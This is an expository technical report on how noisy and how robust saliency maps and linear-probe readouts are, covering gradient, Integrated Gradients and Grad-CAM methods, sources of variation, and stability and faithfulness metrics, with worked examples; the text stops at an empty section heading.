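# Denoising and Robustness of Saliency Maps and Activation Readouts

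## Saliency maps, activation readouts and what counts as noise

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "dog", by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The arithmetic depends on millions of learned weights, so nobody can tell from the weights alone why a photograph got its score. Researchers instead use summaries such as saliency maps and activation readouts. A saliency map gives each input feature (for an image, each pixel) a score that should show how much the feature matters to the output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the picture. An activation readout computes a number or a label from the activations, such as an estimate of whether a sentence is true.

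Saliency maps and activation readouts are often noisy. A saliency map can look like scattered speckle, and a readout can produce different results after a refit. People usually average or filter the results, but whether that helps depends on where the variation came from and what the user wanted to learn.

### Three kinds of map and one readout

The simplest saliency map is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score for class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$ and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear approximation holds, and its weights are the derivatives of the score:

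$$M(x_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

This is the raw gradient map, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. For display, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and reflected copies of the image, so those early pictures were already somewhat smoothed. The score here is the network's output before it is converted into a probability. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) show in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* that the gradient of the probability shrinks to zero as the probability approaches zero or one, so a map computed from the probability would be nearly blank when the network is very confident.

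A derivative describes only a tiny step away from the input, and it can miss a feature that has already done its work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) and averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

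$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

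Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, each of them a small grid of activations that records where in the image some pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

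$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. For the image classifiers VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 × 14 heatmap, which interpolation enlarges to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels, so fine speckle cannot appear in the map, whatever the network computes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes raw maps as noisy and Grad-CAM as coarser but more informative about the class.

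The standard activation readout is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network, take the activations $h$ of one layer, and fit a linear classifier that predicts a label from them:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. For a yes-or-no label, a single weighted sum $w^\top h + b$ is enough. Only $W$ and $b$ change during the fit, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.94 after the first residual block to 0.31 after the last. They also probed a small digit classifier before any training, and the error dropped from 8% to 2% even though the network's weights were still random. A good probe score therefore shows that the label can be recovered from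 the activations, but not that the network learned to represent it or uses it. More elaborate readouts include sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of active features.

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Most of this disagreement is probably not noise. A method with a black baseline measures something different from a method with no baseline, so averaging will not make their results agree.

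### Four sources of variation

Noise in the input is the most familiar source. Camera grain or a slight change in brightness can change the map even though the photograph looks the same to a person and the prediction may stay the same. A map that holds up well under random grain can still fail a stricter test, in which someone deliberately searches for an input that changes it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) restates a definition from earlier work by Ghorbani and co-authors, under which an interpretation is fragile if someone can construct an input that looks identical and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation.

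Randomness in training is less visible because most users have only one network. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and the data are also a sample. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of the image classifier ResNet18 to nearly the same accuracy (87.4% to 89.1%) and compared their raw gradient maps for the same images. They divided the size of the average map by the size of the pixel-by-pixel standard deviation around it. Across their image datasets and networks, this signal-to-noise ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was roughly twice as large as the part they shared. In one comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so much of the variation came from the order of the data and other random choices during training.

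Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness more systematically, using pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout pattern (a random switching-off of units during training) varied. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which features matter most. On images, the sources differed less in their effects. The choice of training data also has a large effect. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's raw gradient map. The overlap, measured as shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set, averaged 0.061, which corresponds to fewer than 60 shared pixels out of 500.

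Explanation methods also introduce sampling error of their own, even when the network and the input stay fixed. Integrated Gradients approximates an integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its function was so nonlinear. If the scores do not add up to the change in output, and so violate completeness, the sum needs more steps. SmoothGrad, which averages raw gradient maps over copies of the input with random noise added, has the same kind of error because it draws a finite number of copies. Methods that search for an explanation can also give different results depending on where they start. *SAM* (2020) reran one of them, which optimises a mask over the image, from several random starting masks for the same image and classifier.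 The heatmaps differed, though less for robust classifiers.

A probe's fitting procedure is part of the method, so variation from the choice of seed and labelled examples counts as this kind of error. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes on seven language models under three seeds. One model scored 0.479, 0.604 and 0.625, and another scored 1.000, 0.979 and 0.979. All the figures are multiples of 1/48 after rounding, so the test set was probably very small and the worst spread amounts to about seven items. Results can vary much less with more data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) fitted part-of-speech probes separately on two sets of about 88,000 words, and the resulting trajectories of a probe-based measure had a median rank correlation of 0.93.

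The remaining source is real fast variation in the function the network has learned. A raw gradient map involves no sampling: the same network and the same image give the same map every time, up to rounding. Its speckle cannot be measurement error. Consider

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x).$$

The function stays within 0.01 of the straight line $x$, yet its derivative swings between −9 and 11. A plot of the derivative would look like noise, but every point on it would be correct. Averaging the derivative over a short stretch of $x$ recovers the slope of 1, which is likely what the user wanted, but discards real variation in the derivative.

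Input noise, training randomness and sampling error are noise in the ordinary sense because they change the result when they should not affect it. Fast variation in the learned function, however, is a property of the function itself. A user may have good reasons to remove it, but the smoothed map then measures something different from the raw one. A viewer cannot tell from a speckled map alone whether the speckle is noise or comes from the function. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test to distinguish faults in the network from faults in the attribution method or artefacts of altered data, so they turned to axioms.

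### Stability, fidelity and faithfulness

Stability is how little a map or readout changes when something that should not matter changes. A claim of stability should name that change. Ye and Farnia study stability to the training sample and point out that it does not imply stability to adversarial changes in the input. Stability also depends on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM maps from their two networks scored 0.872 on structural similarity, where identical images score 1, but the overlap between the top 500 pixels was only 0.110. Blocky maps like these resemble one another even when their peaks are in different places.

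Fidelity to the raw map is how close a smoothed map or readout is to the unsmoothed one for the same network and input. It is easy to compute because both are available.

Faithfulness to the model is how well a map or readout reflects what the model uses in its computation. There is no ground truth for this, so researchers use a proxy. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the patches with the largest effect also scored high in the map. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the raw gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak, and the test is imperfect because masked images are unlike anything in the training data.

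Stability alone does not show that a saliency map is informative about the model. A method that assigns a score of 1 to every pixel of every image for every network is perfectly stable, since adding noise to the image, retraining the network or changing the seed never changes the map. However, that map contains no information about any model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. Raw gradient maps changed as more layers were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation maps did not change on any of the architectures or datasets. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ran a similar procedure and measured how badly a map predicts changes in the output (infidelity) and how much the map changes under small changes to the input (max-sensitivity).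 Infidelity rose sharply from the second or third randomised layer onward, but max-sensitivity hardly changed, so max-sensitivity alone would not have revealed that the model had been destroyed.

High fidelity to the raw map does not prove that a map is good either. The raw map has perfect fidelity to itself, yet it assigns zero to the only input in the one-variable example above.

Readouts have the same gap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which nodes of a language model feed a probe and which feed the model's output. Removing the nodes that feed only the probe collapsed the probe's score but left the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. Removing those that feed only the output flipped the generated text in every case but barely changed the probe's score. A probe can rely on activations that merely correlate with a concept. Similarly, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*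 (2026) finds that the direction in activation space that best predicts a concept is not the one that best changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations.

Papers on saliency maps use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" for closeness to the unsmoothed map, and a footnote in their paper explains it as the "faithfulness" of one map to the other. Selvaraju and colleagues use "faithfulness" for accuracy about the function the model has learned. "Infidelity" in the randomisation experiments also concerns the model, so a map with low infidelity may still have poor fidelity in Ye and Farnia's sense. From here on, this report uses "fidelity" for closeness to the raw map and "faithfulness" for accuracy about the model, whatever word the original paper uses.

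### Debugging a model or studying the world

Which variation should be removed depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know why a deployed classifier mislabelled a scan needs to see that classifier's quirks, including those that would not have appeared with a different training seed. Those quirks are facts about the model, even if they came from randomness in training. A saliency map averaged over 50 retrained networks might not describe any single one of those networks.

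A medical researcher may use a classifier only to learn about the data. In an example from Woerl and colleagues, a network is trained on tissue images to predict how a patient will respond to treatment, and saliency maps are then used to find which visual features carry the prediction. For this purpose, anything in the maps that depends on the network's random starting weights is noise, so Woerl and colleagues average the maps of tens of independently trained networks. More faithful maps would not solve this researcher's problem, because even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member" of a large set of equally good models, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts it.

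A pattern in a saliency map can survive retraining and still reflect a bias in the training data rather than something true of the world. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. Retraining on the original pictures with new seeds would very likely have produced the same maps, because the bias was in the data. Averaging the maps over seeds would have kept the focus on faces and hairstyles and made it look cleaner.

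## Why raw gradient maps look noisy

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method of that name, describes raw gradient maps as "typically visually noisy" and at best roughly aligned with the regions a person would pick out. Differentiation itself, the kinks in ReLU networks, the way networks downsample images, and the random choices made in training all contribute to the noise, in proportions that differ between architectures.

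### Differentiation amplifies fast ripples

Fix all pixels of an image but one, and let $x$ be the value of that pixel. The score can then be written as a sum of waves with frequencies $\omega$, and differentiating the sum takes one more line:

$$f(x) = \int \hat f(\omega)\, e^{2\pi i \omega x}\, d\omega$$

$$f'(x) = \int 2\pi i \omega\, \hat f(\omega)\, e^{2\pi i \omega x}\, d\omega$$

Differentiating a wave of frequency $\omega$ keeps its frequency the same but multiplies its size by $2\pi\omega$. A ripple 100 times smaller than the main trend contributes just as much to the derivative if it is 100 times faster. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, use this argument to explain scattered maps. They describe the gradient as a high-pass filter, meaning that it boosts fast variation relative to slow variation.

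The frequency in this derivation is input-space frequency, that is, how fast the score changes as pixel values change. Speckle is a matter of spatial frequency, how fast the map changes from one pixel to the next. A ripple that involves all pixels at once shows why one does not automatically bring the other:

$$f(x) = a \sin(k \cdot x), \qquad \nabla f(x) = a \cos(k \cdot x)\, k$$

Here $x$ is the whole image, and each entry of $k$ is how strongly one pixel drives the ripple. The cosine is the same for every pixel, so the map has the spatial pattern of $k$. If the ripple responded only to overall brightness, all entries of $k$ would be equal and the map would be flat, however fast the ripple was. A speckled map therefore requires fast ripples for which $k$ is also speckled.

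Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the two kinds of frequency are linked in photographs because neighbouring pixels have strongly correlated values. In the informal version of their theorem, the high-frequency end of the map's spatial spectrum is proportional to that of the network's own spectrum. The proof considers one sharp change in the function, for one training image and one explained image, and the wider argument relies on kernel methods, an idealised mathematical model of neural networks. The link is therefore plausible for trained networks but not established.

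### Kinks and shattered gradients

As long as the same ReLU units stay active (have outputs above zero), the network is a linear function of the image and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches on or off, the function bends and the gradient jumps. In one dimension, a bend is made up of sine waves whose amplitudes shrink as $1/\omega^2$ with frequency $\omega$. Differentiation multiplies each amplitude by $\omega$, so in the gradient they shrink only as $1/\omega$ and the high-frequency waves remain prominent.

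How often the gradient jumps depends on depth. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* to find out why very deep networks were hard to train, not to improve saliency maps. They used randomly weighted networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the output weights of the active units. Moving along the input switches units on one by one, and each adds a random weight, so the derivative changes like a random walk and nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

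The reason is a matter of counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for each of two inputs, and a quarter are active for both. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of paths is active for one input and $(1/4)^L$ for both. Because different paths have uncorrelated random weights, only shared paths make the two gradients alike, and their correlation is

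$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

After ten layers, the correlation has fallen to about 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks (ResNets), because their skip connections add each block's input to its output, which preserves a common part of the gradient. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the training batch, the correlation falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ scales what each block adds. For a 100-layer residual network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$.

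This result has limits as an explanation of noisy saliency maps. The analysis covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also assumes two inputs that share only a quarter of the units in each layer, whereas a photograph and a slightly grainier copy of it probably share many more. Most importantly, it concerns the correlation between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map. Shattering therefore better explains why a map may change abruptly when the image changes than why a single map is speckled.

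Measurements on trained networks fit this interpretation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that depth had little effect on the high spatial frequencies of the gradient, skip connections changed them slightly, and batch normalisation increased them markedly. They note but do not resolve the tension with the earlier finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one concerns similarity between inputs before training, while theirs concerns fine detail within a map after training.

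### Pooling and striding leave checkerboards

Convolutional classifiers shrink the image as they process it. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, such as a block of 2 × 2 cells. During backpropagation, the cell that held the maximum gets the block's entire gradient and the other three get zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among all four. Strided convolutions, which move their window two or more cells at a time, can also leave a regular pattern in the gradient, because the window may cover some cells more often than others. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points to an extreme case in ResNet34 and ResNet50, where a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2 reads only one cell in four, on a fixed grid, so the rest receive no gradient from it.

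Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail each layer adds to the gradient. They computed the gradient's spatial spectrum at every layer, averaged it over all directions, and fitted a straight line to amplitude against frequency. A steeply falling line means a smooth gradient, and a slope near zero means a lot of fine detail. Going backwards through a ResNet50 from the prediction to the image, the slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling step between blocks and stayed about the same within blocks. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling gave gradients with clearly less high-frequency power, although some excess remained at the very highest frequencies.

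In VGG16, an older classifier without skip connections, the other layers seemed to smooth the gradient between pooling steps, so the jumps stood out more. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference.

The jumps alone are weak evidence that pooling is a major cause. Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from different blocks are not comparable, because the grid changes size at every pooling step. Comparing max-pooling with average pooling at the same layer avoids this problem, and the large difference between them is the stronger evidence.

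The checkerboard is still correct as a derivative. If a cell is not the largest in its block, a small enough change to it does not affect the maximum, and so does not affect the score. A larger change could make that cell the new maximum, but the derivative does not capture this. Whether the zeros are misleading therefore depends on the size of change the user is interested in.

### Different seeds give different maps

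Random choices in training add another kind of variation. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18 with different random seeds and found that their raw gradient maps differed more than they agreed. They tested whether their fast training schedule was the cause, but another 30 networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.79, still below 1. Switching from batch normalisation to instance normalisation, which rescales each image separately, raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.702. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function in a VGG19 network did not help either, so the sharp kink in ReLU is probably not the reason the maps differ between seeds.

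The design of the network matters more. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each of many combinations of width and depth on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly with the square root of the width, as expected if a wide layer averages over many parallel paths. It fell with depth, and adding either ReLU or max-pooling caused a large drop. The simplest linear networks have a convex training problem, so training from any seed leads to an equally good and nearly identical solution, while nonlinear networks can reach different ones. It is unclear from the experiments whether these different solutions or amplified numerical errors are the main source of noise in the maps.

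More elaborate saliency methods usually have the same problem. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios over 30 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, estimate a feature's importance by altering or hiding parts of the input and measuring the effect.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 |
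| SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Small differences in the table mean little, partly because the slower methods ran on fewer images (50 for SmoothGrad and LIME). Pure noise averaged over 30 networks would still score about $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$, so the SHAP figures in particular look better than they are. But adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients clearly did not make the maps from different seeds agree. SmoothGrad uses the same network for every noisy copy of the input, so most of what that network learned by accident remains in the average.

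Changing the random seed can change which regions a map highlights, as well as its speckle. For one picture of a golf ball, the regions highlighted by different networks hardly overlapped. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. Blurring the map cannot fix this disagreement, but averaging over networks can, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of networks. Averaging over 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold. For the raw gradient on ResNet18, this would raise the ratio from 0.59 to roughly 3.2, but it requires training 30 networks.

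### Vision transformers have other artefacts

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. The vectors exchange information through attention, a weighted averaging whose weights depend on the image. There is no max-pooling. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) attributes the grid-like patterns in the transformer's maps to the patches and to how attention routes information. Because these patterns are stable across images, they dominate the maps visually but are uninformative about any particular prediction.

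They also identify a source of instability in the gradient. Most layers of a transformer, apart from a constant, multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. In one variable, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[L(x)\,x\big] = L(x) + L'(x)\,x.$$

The layer multiplies its input by $L(x)$, and $L'(x)\,x$ measures how that multiplier would change. With $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the multiplier stays within 1% of 1, yet $L'(x)\,x$ swings between about −10 and 10 when $x$ is near 1. A ReLU has no such term except at its switching point, because its multiplier is constant at 0 or 1 on either side. Attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions do have one. Wróbel and colleagues drop the term because they want to explain the transformation applied to this image, not its sensitivity to tiny changes. That is a reasonable choice, but the result measures something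 different from the raw gradient.

Other work also suggests that explanations of gradient noise in convolutional networks carry over badly to transformers. Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high spatial frequencies from the gradient helped a vision transformer less than it helped convolutional networks, as one would expect if pooling is the main cause of the noise in convolutional networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained transformers with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth alternative. Their theory predicts finer detail in the ReLU maps, but the GELU maps had slightly more. Woerl and colleagues' figures for seed noise may not apply to transformers, which they did not test.

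### Artefact or signal

Muzellec and colleagues call the high-frequency part of the gradient an artefact. If so, its amount should depend on the architecture and hardly at all on training, and removing it should lose no information about how the model responds to changes in the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues hold that it reflects how much the network relies on high-frequency information to make predictions. In that case, preventing the network from learning sharp changes should reduce both the high-frequency part and the network's accuracy, and a map without that part should misrepresent the model.

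The untrained ResNet50 is the best evidence that the speckle is an artefact, since a network with random weights has learned nothing that the speckle could reflect. But it shows only that the amount of fine detail is similar before and after training. The pattern can still differ, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that raw gradient maps change when random weights replace the learned ones. Even if the architecture fixes the overall strength of the speckle, its arrangement could reflect some of what the network learned.

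Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine detail carries information. Adding a small change $\varepsilon$ to an image $x$ should change the score by about $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$. They removed more and more high frequencies from the gradient and compared the change it predicted with the true change. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, and well below that of a gradient of zeros, shuffled values or random noise. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative.

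How widely that conclusion applies depends on the changes tested. The predicted effect is a sum over pixels of $\varepsilon$ times the gradient. When $\varepsilon$ varies smoothly across the image, the rapidly varying part of the gradient cancels out of the sum, even if the model uses it. Only a finely textured $\varepsilon$ tests that part. A filtered gradient can therefore predict the effect of lighting changes very well but still predict the effect of changes in fur texture poorly.

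Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how much they softened the corner of the ReLU. Softer activations gave gradients with less fine detail on Fashion-MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and on Imagenette at two image sizes, with ten seeds each. Pooling is therefore not the only cause. However, the activation function is also part of the architecture, and an untrained network with softened units might show the same drop, so the experiment does not show that the extra detail in ReLU maps reflects anything learned.

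Their accuracy results test more directly whether networks rely on fine detail. When they trained the Imagenette networks until progress levelled off, the softer ones reached lower validation accuracy, as the signal view predicts. They acknowledge that standard ReLU networks have better-tested starting weights and usually converge better, so some of the accuracy gap may arise because the softer networks are harder to train, not because they miss detail.

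It seems safe to say that pooling produces much of the high-frequency power in the gradients of convolutional networks. It is much less certain that the model does not use that power, since a trained network can come to depend on a quirk of its own architecture. A cleaner experiment would keep the architecture fixed and train one copy on labels that depend on fine texture and another on labels that depend on coarse shape. If the fine detail is purely an artefact of pooling, both copies' gradients should show about the same amount of it, and neither copy should respond to finely textured changes in the way the fine detail in its gradient predicts.

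## How stability and faithfulness are measured

A stability test measures how much a map differs before and after a change that should not matter. A faithfulness test makes a change that should matter, such as deleting the highest-scoring pixels or randomizing the model's weights, and checks whether the map is consistent with the result. Both kinds of test can be set up in many ways, and the choice of setup can reverse a ranking of methods.

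### Comparing two maps

Suppose an image has only four pixels and its map changes from $a = (0.9, 0.1, -0.5, 0.3)$ to $b = (0.5, 0.6, -0.4, 0.2)$ after someone adds noise to the image. The simplest comparison is the $\ell_2$ distance:

$$\|a - b\|_2 = \sqrt{0.4^2 + (-0.5)^2 + (-0.1)^2 + 0.1^2} = \sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$$

This distance doesn't reflect where in the image the changes occur. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score in both maps doubles the distance to 1.31, even though the pattern is the same.

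Rank correlation does not depend on units. Spearman's version ranks the pixels of each map from highest to lowest and, if there are no ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. The ranks are (1, 3, 4, 2) in the first map and (2, 1, 4, 3) in the second, so $\rho = 0.4$. Taking absolute values first changes the ranks to (1, 4, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 4), and $\rho$ drops to −0.2. The two maps thus agree or disagree depending on whether a strongly negative score counts as important or as the lowest score of all. Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so a swap between two background pixels with almost equal scores counts as much as a swap at the top. Most pixels in a photograph are background.

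Top-k overlap considers only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels of each map, $T_k(a)$ and $T_k(b)$:

$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a) \cup T_k(b)|}$$

By absolute value, the top two pixels are the first and third in one map and the first and second in the other. The two sets share one of three distinct pixels, which gives 0.33. The measure ignores the order within the top set and everything below the cutoff. Nearby pixels don't count as matches, so a thin highlighted line that moves sideways by one pixel can score zero. Chance agreement depends on $k$. For example, two random sets of 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image overlap by about 0.005.

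The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for one window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{c_1 + 2 m_a m_b}{c_1 + m_a^2 + m_b^2} \cdot \frac{c_2 + 2 s_{ab}}{c_2 + s_a^2 + s_b^2}$$

Here $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the mean scores of the two maps in the window, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ their variances and $s_{ab}$ their covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. If the four pixels form a single window, the SSIM is about 0.73, which looks like much better agreement than an overlap of 0.33. SSIM compares the maps position by position, but it gives the highest scores no special weight. Every window counts equally, so a mismatch at a few peaks may barely change the average. Where both maps are almost blank,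 the constants dominate the fractions and the window scores close to 1. A map with large empty areas can therefore get a high SSIM even if its few bright spots move around.

### Sensitivity and relative stability

To turn a comparison into a stability measure, one has to specify which changes of the input to consider. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, consider every input $y$ within a distance $r$ of the original input $x$. They define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map $\Phi$:

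$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

A low max-sensitivity means a stable map. Nobody can check every $y$, so researchers sample some at random and report the largest change they find, which can only underestimate the true maximum. An older variant, the local Lipschitz constant, divides the change in the map by the distance between the inputs. For the raw gradient of a ReLU network, this ratio can grow without limit, because two inputs on either side of a kink may be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount. Max-sensitivity doesn't divide by this distance, so it stays finite as long as the scores do.

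Neither measure takes account of whether the model itself behaves differently at the two inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small network on a toy dataset and looked at slightly altered copies of its data points. All the copies kept their predicted label, but some had internal activations close to those of the other class. A faithful map should change between such points, so Agarwal and colleagues compare the change in the map with the change in the model. They define relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS) as

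$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\|h(x) - h(x')\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

Here $e_x$ is the map for input $x$, $h(x)$ contains the class scores before they are converted to probabilities, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted label. The small number $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A third measure, relative representation stability, has the same form as RIS but uses hidden-layer activations instead of inputs. Despite their names, all three measures are higher for less stable maps.

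RIS still doesn't account for the model's behaviour. ROS accounts for the output but not for internal changes that don't affect it. It also depends on the scale of the class scores. Doubling every score halves ROS without changing any prediction, so comparing ROS between two networks is risky. Relative representation stability depends on the choice of layer.

Scores near zero can also dominate the numerator, because it divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's score. For the four-pixel maps, the relative changes are 0.44, −5, 0.2 and 0.33, and their combined size is 5.0. Nearly all of it comes from the second pixel, which had a score of only 0.1. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses the name "relative input stability" for a different formula, which divides the size of the whole change by the size of the whole map.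 Its numerator is 0.61 for the same two maps. Published RIS values are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

Which method looks more stable can depend on whether the measure adjusts for the size of the map's scores. When Myana and colleagues tested several methods on ResNet101, max-sensitivity was 0.687 for Integrated Gradients and 0.139 for SmoothGrad, which makes SmoothGrad look about five times as stable. But their version of RIS was 30 for Integrated Gradients and 102 for SmoothGrad, which makes SmoothGrad look less than a third as stable. This is probably because SmoothGrad's scores were much smaller, so the absolute change was small but the relative change was not. Their own method, ERIG, is a variant of Integrated Gradients that spreads the scores more evenly over the pixels. It was almost 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients by max-sensitivity but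 only 28 times as stable by RIS.

### Noise, retraining and worst cases

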